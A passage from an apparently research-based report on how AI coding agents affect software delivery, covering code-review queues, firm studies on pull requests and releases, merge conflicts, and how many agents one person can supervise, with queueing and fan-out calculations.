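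OpenAI also limited communication by dividing its agents into groups whose members could communicate only with each other, and it encouraged the groups to try different approaches. Later it used Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. The group that found the proof had received such guidance. This works like a hierarchy between groups, with OpenAI staff deciding which problems deserved more agents. OpenAI's account does not explain how the 10,000 agents were organised within their group.

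The success on Navier–Stokes does not show that 10,000 agents were necessary, because nobody ran the same model on the problem with 1,000. OpenAI's agents had already solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, using nearly 100 agents for about 50 hours. That is roughly 5,000 agent-hours, compared with as many as 880,000 for Navier–Stokes. Executives put the cost of the larger effort in the "millions of dollars", according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026).

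Finding a proof also suits a very large team unusually well. The agents needed only one of their approaches to succeed, and failed attempts used computing time but didn't damage anyone else's work. GPT-6 Astra then translated the proof into the language of Lean, a program that checks proofs mechanically, in another 17 hours. Most software teams have neither advantage, since nearly every piece has to work with the others and no program can confirm that the finished product is what its users wanted.

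## Integrating and reviewing what agents produce

An agent's change to a software product has to pass through several stages before customers can use it, and some of those stages can't proceed until a person acts.

### From draft to release

Suppose customers report that exported invoices show the wrong currency. Someone describes the problem in the project's issue tracker and assigns it to an agent. The agent works in a branch, a separate line of the code where its changes don't disturb anyone. It saves its fix there in commits and opens a pull request. Once a reviewer approves the changes, someone merges the branch into the main codebase. Customers see the right currency only after someone packages the updated code as a numbered release.

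*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) distinguishes three generations of tools by how far they reach from writing code towards releasing it. Autocomplete, which became popular in 2022, suggests lines as a developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, edit whole files while the developer watches, and can summarise a change for its reviewer. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, work unattended and deliver a finished pull request. People still choose the tasks, do most of the reviewing, decide what goes into a release and publish it.

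Writing code was a small part of the time needed to deliver software even before agents. *When Development Capacity Is Not the Constraint* summarises data from the software vendor Tasktop on the time work takes to go from idea to production. Planning took 48 percent of that time, creating 8 percent and releasing 44 percent. If an agent cut the creating time to zero, a feature that used to take 100 days would take 92. Tasktop sold software for managing this process, so it had an interest in the result.

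### How a review queue behaves

*AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. Forty-five percent named review capacity as the biggest bottleneck in delivering software, and half said that pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25 percent since they adopted AI coding tools. CodeRabbit, which sells an AI reviewer, sponsored the survey, but queueing theory is an independent reason to expect that a rise in pull requests of that size could cause trouble.

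Suppose a reviewer can handle an average of ten requests a week, or one every half day. In the simplest queueing model, requests arrive at random, the time each one takes varies randomly around the average, and the reviewer takes them in order. If the reviewer can handle μ requests a week and λ arrive, the average request takes

1/(μ − λ)

weeks from submission to the end of its review.

| Requests arriving per week | Average time per request | Average number waiting or under review |
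|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1 working day | 1 |
| 8 | half a week | 4 |
| 9 | 1 week | 9 |
| 9.5 | 2 weeks | 19 |
| 9.9 | 10 weeks | 99 |

When nine requests arrive each week, the reviewer has a tenth of the week free. Yet the average request, which needs half a day of the reviewer's time, takes a week to get through review. This is because requests arrive in bunches, and the reviewer can't use free time on Tuesday to read something that arrives on Thursday.

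The effect of an increase in requests therefore depends on how busy the reviewer already is. If requests rise by 23 percent, a reviewer who used to get five a week takes 1.3 days to return each one instead of one day. A reviewer who used to get eight takes more than six weeks instead of half a week. Above ten a week, the queue never stops growing. Real reviewers would start skimming, work late or ask colleagues to stop submitting long before that, so a rise in volume may lead to hurried reviews instead of long waits.

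### Firms that adopted coding agents

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) tracks the work inside companies using data from Jellyfish, whose software helps companies analyse their engineering teams' activity. Jellyfish combines code records, issue trackers, calendars and staff records with data on the use of GitHub Copilot, Cursor and Claude Code.

The firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton used a staggered difference-in-differences design. They compared each firm's change after adoption with the change over the same period at firms that had not yet adopted the tools or never did. This measures the effect of adoption only if the firms would have changed in similar ways without the tools. Chen and Stratton argue that the timing of adoption depended largely on how long security checks, legal approval and pilots took. That is plausible, though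 a firm expecting a busy year might also hurry its approvals.

The paper has changed substantially during 2026. The table's August figures for code and finished work come from the paper, while the August figures for reviews come from an AI-written article, Pipeline Mag's *Coding Agents Write More Code, but Reviewers Keep Sending It Back* (2026). The November figures come from Woodruff's summary in *Code Review Is the Bottleneck. That's the Good News* (2026).

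| After adopting agents | August 2026 version | November 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in the study | 718 | 655 |
| Data run until | March 2026 | August 2026 |
| Lines of code | +30% | +44% |
| Pull requests | +23% | +35.7% |
| Review time | +49% | +56.1% (submission to approval) |
| Comments per pull request | +35% | +38.6% |
| Finished work (resolved issues) | No significant rise | +13.7%, borderline significant |

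An issue counts as resolved once the code is in production. In the August version, Chen and Stratton ruled out a rise of more than 12 percent in resolved issues. Bigger issues could have hidden a gain, so they used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer. The average predicted length did not change.

The November estimate of 13.7 percent is above the August maximum. The effect may have grown, because the later data cover five more months, in which coding agents improved. The set of firms also changed, which could instead explain the difference. The August result was that agents produce more code but no more finished work. Now a modest gain in finished work seems plausible.

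Pass-through is the share of a gain at one stage of work that reaches the finished product. In the November version, a 44 percent gain in lines of code became a 13.7 percent gain in resolved issues, a pass-through of about 31 percent. The pass-through from pull requests was about 38 percent. The older AI assistants, which suggest code but do not carry out tasks, had essentially no effect on resolved issues.

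The firms responded by moving people from coding to review. In the November version, Chen and Stratton estimate that labour on coding fell 22.7 percent and labour on review rose 43.4 percent. Some of the time that agents saved on writing code therefore went into checking it.

### Why reviews take longer

Higher volume alone could produce a delay of about the observed size. In the queue model, 23 percent more requests lengthen the average time by 49 percent if the reviewer was already busy about 59 percent of the time, a believable load. Harjot Gill, CodeRabbit's chief executive, told Kerner that volume is rising because anyone can now turn an idea into code. Product managers used to discard weak ideas before anyone wrote code because engineers' time was expensive, he said, but now reviewers have to discard them.

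However, extra volume should lengthen the wait for a reviewer, not the review itself. In the November version, pull requests waited 59.9 percent longer for a reviewer, and the review then took 58.5 percent longer. The total rose by less than either part, presumably because Chen and Stratton estimated each separately. If review time includes the time the author spends making corrections, the 58.5 percent does not measure extra hours of reading, but it still suggests that each request needed more work.

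Change requests show the same pattern. In the August version, the share of pull requests that reviewers sent back for changes rose from 13 to 25 percent, while the average pull request size did not change significantly.

Sending work back also lengthens the review queue. Suppose each rejected pull request is resubmitted once. Before adoption, 100 pull requests would need 113 reviews. After adoption, the same team submits 123 pull requests, which would need about 154 reviews. Pull requests rise by 23 percent and reviews by 36 percent, not counting any extra time per review.

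Pipeline Mag concludes that the drafts agents submit are less finished and that firms should fix the drafts instead of adding reviewers. In Chen and Stratton's model, AI can change both the number and the quality of drafts, but their data don't measure quality directly.

The rise in comments is weaker evidence than it seems. By March 2026 nearly 80 percent of the firms had used AI review tools, and those tools wrote 23.3 percent of review comments. If the count includes those, and the tools wrote none before adoption, comments written by people rose by only about 4 percent per pull request.

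A stricter approval rule could produce the same pattern even if the drafts did not change. One junior engineer told Chen and Stratton that the company began requiring senior approval for AI-generated code after AI-generated commits caused outages. Only one senior engineer on the project could approve changes, and that person reviewed the junior engineer's work about once a week. The account comes from one of 21 interviews, so it shows that this can happen but not how common it is.

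In the queue model, when nine requests arrive each week, two reviewers who can each handle ten a week and can both take any request complete them in an average of about two thirds of a day. If such a rule disqualifies one of them, the average rises to a week. Not knowing the code has the same effect. In the November version, people who already knew the code carried out 82.8 percent of reviews. A newly hired reviewer therefore shortens the queue only after learning the code, and the overloaded reviewers would have to do the teaching.

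A general change in how developers review is a less likely cause. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers in 103 open-source repositories before and after agents arrived, along with 228 developers in repositories without agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive in both groups, whereas in the Jellyfish firms, adopters' reviews slowed down relative to those of other firms. Volunteers who maintain open-source projects have less reason than an employer to insist on a thorough review, which may explain part of the contrast. Awan did find one large change associated with agents. Pull request descriptions became 76.8 percent longer, which could save reviewers work or add to their reading.

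Volume probably explains much of the longer wait, but it does not explain why reviewers rejected twice the share of pull requests. Either the drafts got worse or the reviewers got stricter, and firm-wide averages can't show which. Comparing agents' and people's pull requests within one firm, under one approval rule, could show this. Woodruff reports that bug reports per developer did not change significantly after adoption, and infers that reviewers are catching the extra faults. But the number of bug reports is only weak evidence of how many faults reviewers catch.

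Many organisations now use AI reviewers to reduce the load. *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk* (2026) collected 54,713 review comments that three of these agents had left in 341 open-source Python repositories. An AI reviewer saves time only if its findings take less time to judge than to discover. Lee (2026), in *The Gaps Agent-Scale Engineering Just Exposed*, gives the example of a tool that reports ten problems, of which three lead to useful corrections and the other seven waste a person's time. The tools could hardly have made much difference in the Jellyfish firms by March 2026, because they had commented on only 10.8 percent of pull requests. In Kerner's survey, 47 percent of respondents said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that those agents had written, so the share of pull requests with AI comments has probably risen since.

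### How much of the gain reaches a release

Chen and Stratton followed work only as far as the issues a firm had resolved. Demirer, Musolff and Yang measured each stage separately for individual developers. They combined the public records of more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the site where most open-source projects keep their code, with Microsoft's internal data on who used GitHub Copilot. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, because a comparison group from the same year might have included people using AI tools in private.

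The table gives the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. "Projects" means the number of different repositories a developer worked on. Developers who adopt newer tools tend to keep the older ones, so the totals are the sums of the three effects, rounded.

| | Lines of code | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
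| Interactive agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Autonomous agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | not estimated |
| Total | +1,630% | +290% | +180% | +150% | +50% | +30% |

Commits rose by 180 percent and releases by 30 percent, but the release figure leaves out autonomous agents, which cannot publish releases. For autocomplete and interactive agents alone, commits rose by about 140 percent and releases by 30 percent, so releases grew about 21 percent as much as commits.

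Agents write wordy code, which inflates the first two columns. But that cannot explain why releases rise so much less than commits, neither of which depends on code length. Excitement about a new tool also can't fully explain the rise in commits. Demirer and colleagues tested this by applying the same method to developers who adopted two non-AI tools. After an initial burst of activity, commits returned to normal in one group and settled about 23 percent higher in the other, far below the 109 percent increase for interactive agents.

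The release figures are the least certain in the table. Most developers had published no release in the weeks before adoption, so the researchers had to leave them out of that column. The gain was 29 percent for people who adopted Claude Code and close to zero for those who adopted GitHub's interactive agent or OpenAI's Codex, which may reflect the kinds of developers who chose each tool. Release counts also don't measure how much work each release contains. A project that publishes a new version on the first of every month will have the same number of releases after adopting agents, even if each one contains much more.

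A blog commentary with the same title as the paper, *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), objects to treating software as a production line because one commit often changes fifty files. The commentator still finds it useful to think of the work in stages, since human approval and coordination matter more in the later ones.

The number of new apps on Apple's App Store rose from 30,000–50,000 a month in 2023 to about 100,000 in April 2026. But the total number of ratings that each month's new apps collected in their first three months stayed roughly level, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 percent during 2025. Demirer and colleagues cannot tell whether the extra apps are poor or people have no more time to discover them.

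### Why a doubling becomes 21 percent

To explain the shrinking gains, Demirer and colleagues model software as a series of stages, each combining the previous stage's output with human effort, such as reading a change and deciding whether it fits. How much of a gain at one stage carries through to the next depends on the elasticity of substitution, or how easily more of one input can make up for a lack of the other. At an elasticity of zero, the inputs are like left and right shoes, and extra left shoes are useless. Both inputs remain essential at any elasticity below one, while above one, enough of one input can replace the other.

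Suppose that AI multiplies the incoming work by A while human effort stays the same. The result of the stage is then multiplied by

(θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here σ is the elasticity and θ is the weight of the incoming work, between 0 and 1. Demirer and colleagues estimate that σ is 0.25, so ρ is −3.

Suppose a team's reviewers approve 100 agent-submitted changes a week, and the two inputs have equal weight, so θ = 0.5. If the agents submit twice as much, then A = 2 and A^−3 is one eighth. The bracket is 0.5 × 0.125 + 0.5 = 0.5625, and 0.5625^(−1/3) is 1.21, so the team approves 121 changes a week, a gain of 21 percent. If the agents submit a thousand times as much, the first term is nearly zero and the result is 0.5^(−1/3), or 1.26. The team never approves more than 126 changes a week, however much the agents produce.

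The elasticity makes a large difference to this limit, as the same stage shows with other values.

| Elasticity | Gain if AI output doubles | Largest possible gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (shoes) | 0% | 0% |
| 0.25 | 21% | 26% |
| 0.5 | 33% | 100% |
| 1 | 41% | unlimited |
| Infinite (perfect substitutes) | 50% | unlimited |

Human effort becomes more valuable as AI output grows. Once agents submit far more than reviewers can use, 10 percent more review time yields about 10 percent more approved changes. Consistent with this, the Jellyfish firms were moving labour toward review.

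Equal weights keep the arithmetic simple, but Demirer and colleagues estimate a weight of 0.75 for the incoming work. With that weight, doubling the AI output raises the result of one stage by 43 percent, and no increase in AI output can raise it by more than 59 percent. But a line of code passes through five later stages before it reaches a release, and each stage reduces the gain. Starting from the measured gain for autocomplete and applying the formula five times gives the following.

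| Autocomplete | Measured gain | Gain from the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 228% | (starting value) |
| Files | 51% | 54% |
| Commits | 36% | 30% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 19% |
| Projects | 14% | 13% |
| Releases | 10% | 9% |

The formula fits well, though a good fit was likely with two adjustable parameters and only five data points. It also implies that if autocomplete had produced an unlimited quantity of code, releases would have risen by about 9.5 percent, compared with 9.1 percent for the actual 228 percent gain in code. On these assumptions, writing code even faster would have added almost no further releases by 2022.

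Yet interactive agents raised releases by 20 percent, according to Demirer and colleagues, because they also help at stages after writing code. When the researchers assumed that these agents only wrote lines of code, their model's predictions for files, commits and pull requests were about two thirds too low. Similarly, autonomous agents had a larger measured effect on pull requests than on commits because they open pull requests themselves.

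The 0.25 estimate is therefore best read as evidence that speeding up a single early stage brings little unless the later stages also speed up. It should not be taken as a ceiling on what agents can do. Demirer and colleagues, who call the estimate suggestive, fitted it to autocomplete data alone, assumed the same value at every stage, and held human effort fixed, whereas the Jellyfish firms moved people into review.

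Chen and Stratton's model leads to the same conclusion with larger numbers. The November version simulates output until 2031. Output rises by 57.8 percent and then levels off if review continues at its current pace, and rises by 341.4 percent if review speeds up as fast as coding. These are projections from a stylised model, but the gap between them shows why managers will want to shorten reviews. Woodruff points out that a team can do this by making changes easier to understand or by approving them with less thought, and that both look the same on a dashboard.

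### Changes that collide

Even a correct change can conflict with another change. In the invoice example, suppose one agent corrects the line of code that prints the currency while a second agent, working from the same starting copy, edits that line to add commas to large amounts. The first merge succeeds. At the second, Git, the version-control system that most teams use, finds two different versions of the line and reports a merge conflict, which someone must resolve by choosing between them before the merge can continue.

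Other collisions give no warning when the branches are merged. One agent may rename a function and update every place that uses it, while another adds new code that uses the old name. The edits are on different lines, so Git merges both, and the program breaks. Each agent's tests pass on its own branch, and only a test of the combined code reveals the fault. The unsettled rounding rule in Destefanis and Aste's invoice task was worse, because the combined program ran without any error.

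*The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study largely by OpenAI staff, found that more than 10 percent of Codex users manage three or more agents at once at some point each week. Giving each agent its own copy of the code stops the agents from overwriting each other's changes as they work, but conflicts between those changes then appear at the merge.

Any two unmerged changes can conflict, so the number of possible conflicts grows like the number of communication channels. If one pair in fifty conflicts, ten open changes produce 0.9 conflicts on average, and thirty produce 8.7. That rate is illustrative, and the actual rate depends heavily on how the team divides the work. Two agents working on invoices may conflict every day, while two in unrelated parts of the product may never conflict.

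Slow reviews make this worse, since a change can conflict with others for as long as it stays open. In the queue model, a reviewer who receives eight requests a week has four open on average, and one who receives nine has nine open. Four open changes form 6 pairs that could conflict, and nine form 36. One extra request a week therefore doubles the delay and could multiply the conflicts by about six. Each conflict then sends a change back to its author, and perhaps to the reviewer again.

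An agent can often resolve a conflict over a single line. But to choose correctly, it has to know why each change was made, and those reasons may be recorded only in the sessions that produced the changes.

### Rework after the merge

A merged change can still take up the team's time if someone has to rewrite it soon afterwards. Researchers measure this rework as churn, the amount of code that people or agents later change or delete. *Investigating Autonomous Agent Contributions in the Wild* (Popescu, Gros and colleagues, 2026) compared the work of people with that of five agents (Codex, Claude Code, GitHub Copilot, Google's Jules and Devin) in about 110,000 open-source pull requests from June to August 2025. The agents' code showed more churn over time.

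This correlation has several possible causes. The agents may have written worse code, but most of their pull requests went to repositories that few people follow, where a lone developer may rewrite everything weekly regardless of who wrote it. Agents also make code easy to replace, and a developer who has one rebuild a page three times to compare the results has created churn without making a mistake. The agents studied also date from mid-2025. Pipeline Mag mentions one contrary case, in which Spotify argued from a flat rework rate that agent-written pull requests are no riskier than others.

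Popescu and colleagues also cite earlier studies relevant to reviewers' workload. In one, nearly 55 percent of 567 pull requests written with Claude Code were merged without revision, and the rest needed further work. In another, a developer submitted 164 agent-written pull requests in three days, after submitting 176 of their own in three years. That developer's reviewers went from roughly one request a week to about 55 a day.

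Rework joins the same review queue as new work. Suppose that a reviewer who can handle ten requests a week receives eight new ones, and that one merged change in ten needs a follow-up. Follow-ups raise the load to 8.8 requests a week, and the average time a request spends waiting and in review rises from two and a half working days to more than four. A team that counts merged pull requests would record the follow-ups as 10 percent more output.

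### When the source-control system is the bottleneck

With enough changes, the software that merges them also reaches its limit. Anthropic keeps its code in a single repository shared across the company. Daily merges rose from about 2,500 in May 2026 to more than 30,000 in September, according to Lee, a consultant who sells a product for tracking agents' work. Source control became a bottleneck, and Anthropic moved the repository from Git to its own system, Scion.

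At 2,500 merges a day, a change lands about every 35 seconds, and at 30,000, about every three seconds. If a test run takes ten minutes, about 17 other changes merge during it at the lower rate and more than 200 at the higher rate, so every change has been tested against an outdated version of the codebase. A team can keep up by testing changes in batches, but then one faulty change delays everything in its batch.

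Few companies will have this problem soon, and an internal system is not an option for most of them. Lee's wider point, that speeding up one part of the process exposes the limits of the next, applies at any size. Lee also notes that a count of merged changes does not measure how much human effort went into them. At Anthropic's volume, spending ten minutes reading each change would take 5,000 hours a day, the full working day of 625 people. Even a team with far fewer changes has to decide which ones a person will read.

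## How many agents one person can direct

Before an agent's pull request reaches a reviewer, the person who started the agent has to write the brief, answer its questions, check that it is still on track and tell it what to do next. This takes little time for one agent, but at some number of agents it fills the day. Robotics researchers worked out a formula for that number in the early 2000s, when they wanted one operator to control several robots.

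### Fan-out

Olsen and Goodrich, in *Metrics for Evaluating Human-Robot Interactions* (2003), measured a robot's autonomy by its neglect time, which is how long it can work usefully while nobody attends to it. Interaction time is how long the operator then needs to set it going again. The share of the operator's time that one robot takes up is

interaction time ÷ (interaction time + neglect time),

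and the reciprocal of that share is the fan-out, the number of robots one person can keep busy.

Suppose a coding agent works alone for 30 minutes, and the person running it then spends six minutes reviewing the result and giving the next instruction. The agent takes up six minutes of every 36, or a sixth of the person's time, so the person can direct six agents without any of them having to wait. With a seventh, there is always an agent waiting for the person's attention.

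To estimate how many robots one person can direct, Olsen and Wood's *Fan-out* (2004) divides a robot's activity time, including any work it does while the operator is instructing it, by its interaction time. An agent that keeps working through those six minutes is active for all 36, so one person can again direct six agents. The agents don't have to be alike. Crandall, Goodrich and colleagues (2005), in *Validating Human–Robot Interaction Schemes in Multitasking Environments*, used neglect time to identify which mixed teams of robots one person could manage. In the coding example, an agent on a delicate task that needs half of the person's time leaves enough time for three of the less demanding agents.

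Better agents can work alone for longer. In Anthropic's 2025 transcripts, the longest run of actions without human input roughly doubled in six months. If neglect time doubled to 60 minutes and interaction time stayed at six minutes, fan-out would rise from six to 11. But a longer run usually leaves more to check, and if interaction time doubled too, fan-out would still be six.

The number of agents a person can direct therefore depends heavily on how much of their output the person reads. *ParallelPilot* (Long, Shi and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements in which coding agents wrote 34 to 47 tokens a second, while an average adult reads about 5.3. At those speeds, half an hour of continuous writing takes between three and four and a half hours to read, so the fan-out for someone who reads everything is about 1.1. The true figure is somewhat higher because agents spend part of their time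 running tests. Still, a person who gives each agent six minutes per half hour can read only 2 or 3 percent of what a continuously writing agent produces. Someone who directs six agents therefore leaves most of their output unread, whether or not they realize it.

### Switching, and agents that ask at the same time

The basic formula leaves out the time it takes to switch between agents. One developer told Long and colleagues that, on returning to a window, they could not remember or even find what they had told the agent there. Suppose it takes three minutes to recall what an agent was doing before the six minutes of useful interaction can start. Each agent then takes nine minutes of every 39, and the fan-out falls from six to about four.

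The formula also assumes that agents need attention one at a time. In practice, two may finish together, and then none may need attention for a quarter of an hour. The table shows the results when working and interaction times vary randomly around 30 and six minutes, with no time lost switching between agents. Unlike the review queue in the previous section, the queue of waiting agents can't grow forever, because an agent makes no new requests while it waits.

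| Agents | Share of the person's time in use | Agents working at any moment | Average wait for the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 32% | 1.6 | 1 min |
| 4 | 60% | 3.0 | 4 min |
| 6 | 81% | 4.0 | 9 min |
| 8 | 93% | 4.6 | 16 min |
| 10 | 98% | 4.9 | 25 min |

With six agents, four are working at any moment instead of the five that perfect timing would allow. Going from six agents to ten adds less than one working agent, nearly triples the wait and uses up almost all of the person's free time. If each switch also takes three minutes, only about three of the six agents are working at any moment. The person is then busy 93 percent of the time and spends a third of that time recalling context.

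Agents' requests also come on top of ordinary interruptions. Microsoft found that people using its office software are interrupted by a meeting, email or notification every two minutes on average. Six agents on a 36-minute cycle would add a request every six minutes. That is a third more interruptions, and each request would need several minutes of thought.

Agents can reduce this by looking for answers before they ask. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of two Codex agents that stop at the same moment. One is building a daily sales report and needs to know which time zone defines a business day. The other is building a checkout and needs to know whether customers can combine a coupon with a loyalty discount. Either answer might be in the project's records, but a search takes time and may find nothing.

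Each failed search makes it more likely that the fact was never recorded, so the next search is less likely to succeed. Suppose half of all missing facts are on record, and one search finds a recorded fact half the time. The first search succeeds 25 percent of the time, the second 17 percent and the third 10 percent. At some point the agent does better to ask the person. When to ask also depends on the other agents, since every question delays whoever else needs that person. Wang and colleagues prove that no rule that considers each agent separately can be optimal. They also show that an agent with other work left may do better to ask early, because it can keep working while it waits.

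Their own rule estimates how much each pair of tasks would delay each other. In 864 simulated sets of three or four tasks, it lowered a combined measure of delays, searches and the person's time by an average of 18 to 31 percent compared with three standard rules. The model assumes that the person always answers correctly and that the software has the true odds of a successful search, which a real system would have to estimate.

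Current agents are not good at signalling which question matters most. *Anthropic and the changing nature of work* (Hochstein, 2026) quotes an Anthropic engineer who likened them to children who sound as alarmed about an unopened juice box as about a cut finger. The person directing them then has to look at every request to decide which to answer first, which is itself a switch of attention.

### How many agents developers actually run

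Most developers seem to stop well short of six. Long and colleagues interviewed 14 people at Microsoft who regularly run several coding sessions at once. Eight usually ran three, and most ran between two and four. The most they had ever run at once ranged from three to eight, although one also described handing small, isolated issues to 20 sessions in the cloud. They started extra sessions mainly to fill the time while the first one worked, and all 14 said coordinating and monitoring the sessions took real effort. One who ran five or six was "pretty much always answering questions from the machine". Others came back to a session and found it stuck on a question they had missed.

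The researchers then built a dashboard that plans which tasks can run side by side, logs each session and flags agents that need input. Sixteen developers had 20 minutes to use it on a small project with six tickets and 20 minutes to work on a similar project without it.

| Average per developer | Without the dashboard | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Most agents running at once | 2.31 | 3.25 |
| Tickets finished, out of six | 4.19 | 5.69 |
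| Tickets finished per minute | 0.272 | 0.445 |
| Agents they would be comfortable supervising in future | 2.56 | 4.00 |

Output per minute rose by 63 percent while the peak number of agents rose by 41 percent, so the extra agent probably explains only part of the gain. The planning tool may also have prevented collisions between tasks, and faster answers may have kept agents busier. The participants did not feel significantly more in control, or more successful when they redirected an agent. They also had no code to review or merge, which causes much of the delay in real projects. Better tools can evidently raise the number of agents a person keeps working, but these results are weaker evidence about how many agents' work the person understands.

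The developers chose how many agents to run, so the experiment cannot show how output changes with that number. Measuring this would require assigning people to run one, three or six agents on comparable work.

Many users would rather hear from agents less often. Of the 21 experienced users surveyed in *Hedwig* (2026), 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected happened. Fewer check-ins would lengthen neglect time. But 12 of the 21 worried that they were losing their understanding of the codebase, and a person who understands less of the code needs more time for each interaction.

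### Workload and fatigue

Directing agents can reduce a person's workload and still be tiring. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026. Eighty-three percent said that agents had cut their workload, and 63 percent rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely mentally demanding. Half of the sample reported both, close to the 52 percent expected if the two answers were unrelated, so developers whose workload fell do not seem to have found supervision less demanding.

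The sample was not representative, and Wu, Wermke and colleagues kept only 203 of 583 submissions, discarding 251 because the respondents had answered too quickly. They also found that the amount of autonomy developers gave their agents varied much more by developer than by type of task. Two people with the same tools may therefore have quite different fan-outs.

Boston Consulting Group and the University of California, Riverside ran a broader survey of 1,488 full-time American workers. *AI overuse could spark "brain fry," new research finds* (Axios, 2026) reports that 14 percent of those who used AI said they had experienced mental fatigue from using or overseeing it beyond their capacity. The people most at risk used several tools or oversaw several agents. ITPro reports rates of 26 percent in marketing, 18 percent in software development and about 9 percent in management. Managers may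 report less fatigue because delegating is already part of their job, or because they spend less of the day with AI.

Particle News reports that high oversight was associated with 14 percent more mental effort and 19 percent more information overload. Self-rated productivity rose with the number of AI tools up to three and fell beyond that. Someone with one coding tool may run ten agents and someone with four tools may run none, so the peak at three tools is not directly comparable to the three sessions that were typical at Microsoft. The survey results could also arise because demanding jobs lead people to use more AI and to feel more tired.

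BCG's *When Using AI Leads to "Brain Fry"* adds that AI can help people avoid emotional exhaustion when it replaces repetitive work, but that intense oversight causes strain. The newsletter *AI Brain Fry* explains the strain by the amount of work an agent can produce. Four hours a week spent managing a person produce about 40 hours of work, while the same four hours spent on an agent that never stops produce 168 hours, all of which somebody may have to check.

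The fan-out formula assumes that a person can spend the time when agents are working on directing more agents, but people need some of that time to rest. Fortune (2026) describes a study from the University of California, Berkeley, in which employees wrote more prompts during what would have been natural breaks. The developers at Microsoft also described using other sessions to fill the pauses they once had while code compiled.

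### Anthropic's study of its own staff

The most detailed data on people who direct many agents come from Anthropic, which sells agents. In *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (2026), Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues studied their employer's workforce in October. According to *The Agent Workforce Kit* (Dominguez, 2026), they used personnel records, logs of agent use, calendars, Slack messages, hiring managers' scorecards and 17 interviews. *'An army of Claudes, with every one asking for my attention'* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports the main figures on supervision.

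| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Hours worked by agents for each hour worked by employees, August 2026 | 6 |
| Share of session time that agents spent waiting for a person | 80% |
| Share of sessions devoted to managing agents | 22%, up from 10% |
| Median time in meetings, compared with a year earlier | +20% |
| The same for technical staff who manage no one | +16% |

The six-to-one figure covers interactive agents, which employees start and steer themselves. It does not show that a typical employee runs six agents at once, because six hours of agent work for each hour of a 40-hour week come to 240 hours, which 1.4 agents could do by running day and night. The ratio also varied widely around this average, and was 19 to one in the research departments, according to a Korean summary, *Anthropic 사내 고용 변화* (2026).

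The 80 percent figure is hard to interpret by itself. In the queueing example above, agents would spend 80 percent of their time waiting for or receiving attention if one person had about 25 of them open. But a session also waits while its owner is at lunch, in a meeting or busy with something more important. Someone with three open sessions and other things to do could produce the same figure without being overloaded by the agents.

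The volume of text agents produce is better evidence that attention is scarce. According to Hochstein, reading a week of agents' output at 250 words a minute would take an employee 12 hours in marketing and communications, 26 in legal and policy, 43 in finance and 424 in engineering and research. An engineer reading for 40 hours would get through less than a tenth of it. Nobody needs to read all of it, since much of what an agent writes on the way to a result is of no further use, but Anthropic's engineers have to choose what to read, and choose well.

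Employees have responded by managing agents more systematically, which Wilmers and colleagues call "meta-work". Hochstein mentions writing specifications for multi-agent runs, reviewing agents' performance, and building an agent that sorts other agents' requests. The 22 percent is a share of Claude sessions. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says AI Agents Cut Its Entry-Level Hiring* (2026), which summarises a Guardian article, gives it as a share of employees' time, which would be a much stronger claim. A session about managing agents may take two minutes or a whole afternoon, so the share of sessions is only a rough measure of how much of the working week goes into supervision.

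Outside researchers have questioned why Anthropic published the study. Julián Posada, a social scientist at Yale, told the Guardian that it was written from the perspective of a company that wants to sell shares, and that no outside auditor had assessed it. Anthropic was preparing for a stock market listing at the time. Dylan Baker of the Distributed AI Research Institute said of the "bottleneck" framing, "That's such a strange way to put it." Neither researcher identified a wrong number, but their objections are a reason to look at what the company chose to measure. Describing human attention as the limit also implies that the product isn't.

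### Does it matter if agents are idle?

Hochstein, who writes about software reliability, notes that the study doesn't discuss whether keeping agents busy matters to the business. The objection is strong because an employer pays staff even when they have nothing to do, while an agent waiting for a reply uses almost no computing power. Having several idle agents may be a cheap way to make sure that one is ready whenever the person is.

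In the queueing table, a person directing four agents has 40 percent of their time left for other things, such as thinking about what to build. With ten agents, the person has 2 percent left and gains less than two additional working agents. A firm that wants to maximise agents' working hours would choose ten, but one that cares about the quality of decisions might reasonably choose four, or two.

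Idle agents matter when the wait delays something someone needs, or when the extra work would be worth having. The study provides some evidence that agents' work is valuable. The same employees produced more as they adopted new AI tools, and in a comparison described in the Korean summary, 192 engineers who adopted agents went on to add much more code than 74 who did not. Wilmers and colleagues acknowledge that engineers did not adopt agents at random times. Even if agents caused the whole gain, it shows that they are useful despite long waits, but not that shorter waits would increase output. In the Jellyfish firms, only about a third of the gain in code became finished work.

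### Meetings between people

People at Anthropic spent more time in meetings after adopting agents, though they might need fewer if agents took over enough work. Wilmers and colleagues suggest that engineers now do more strategic work, which requires more conversation. Hochstein reports an observation from the study that when people take a break from managing agents, they usually go into a meeting.

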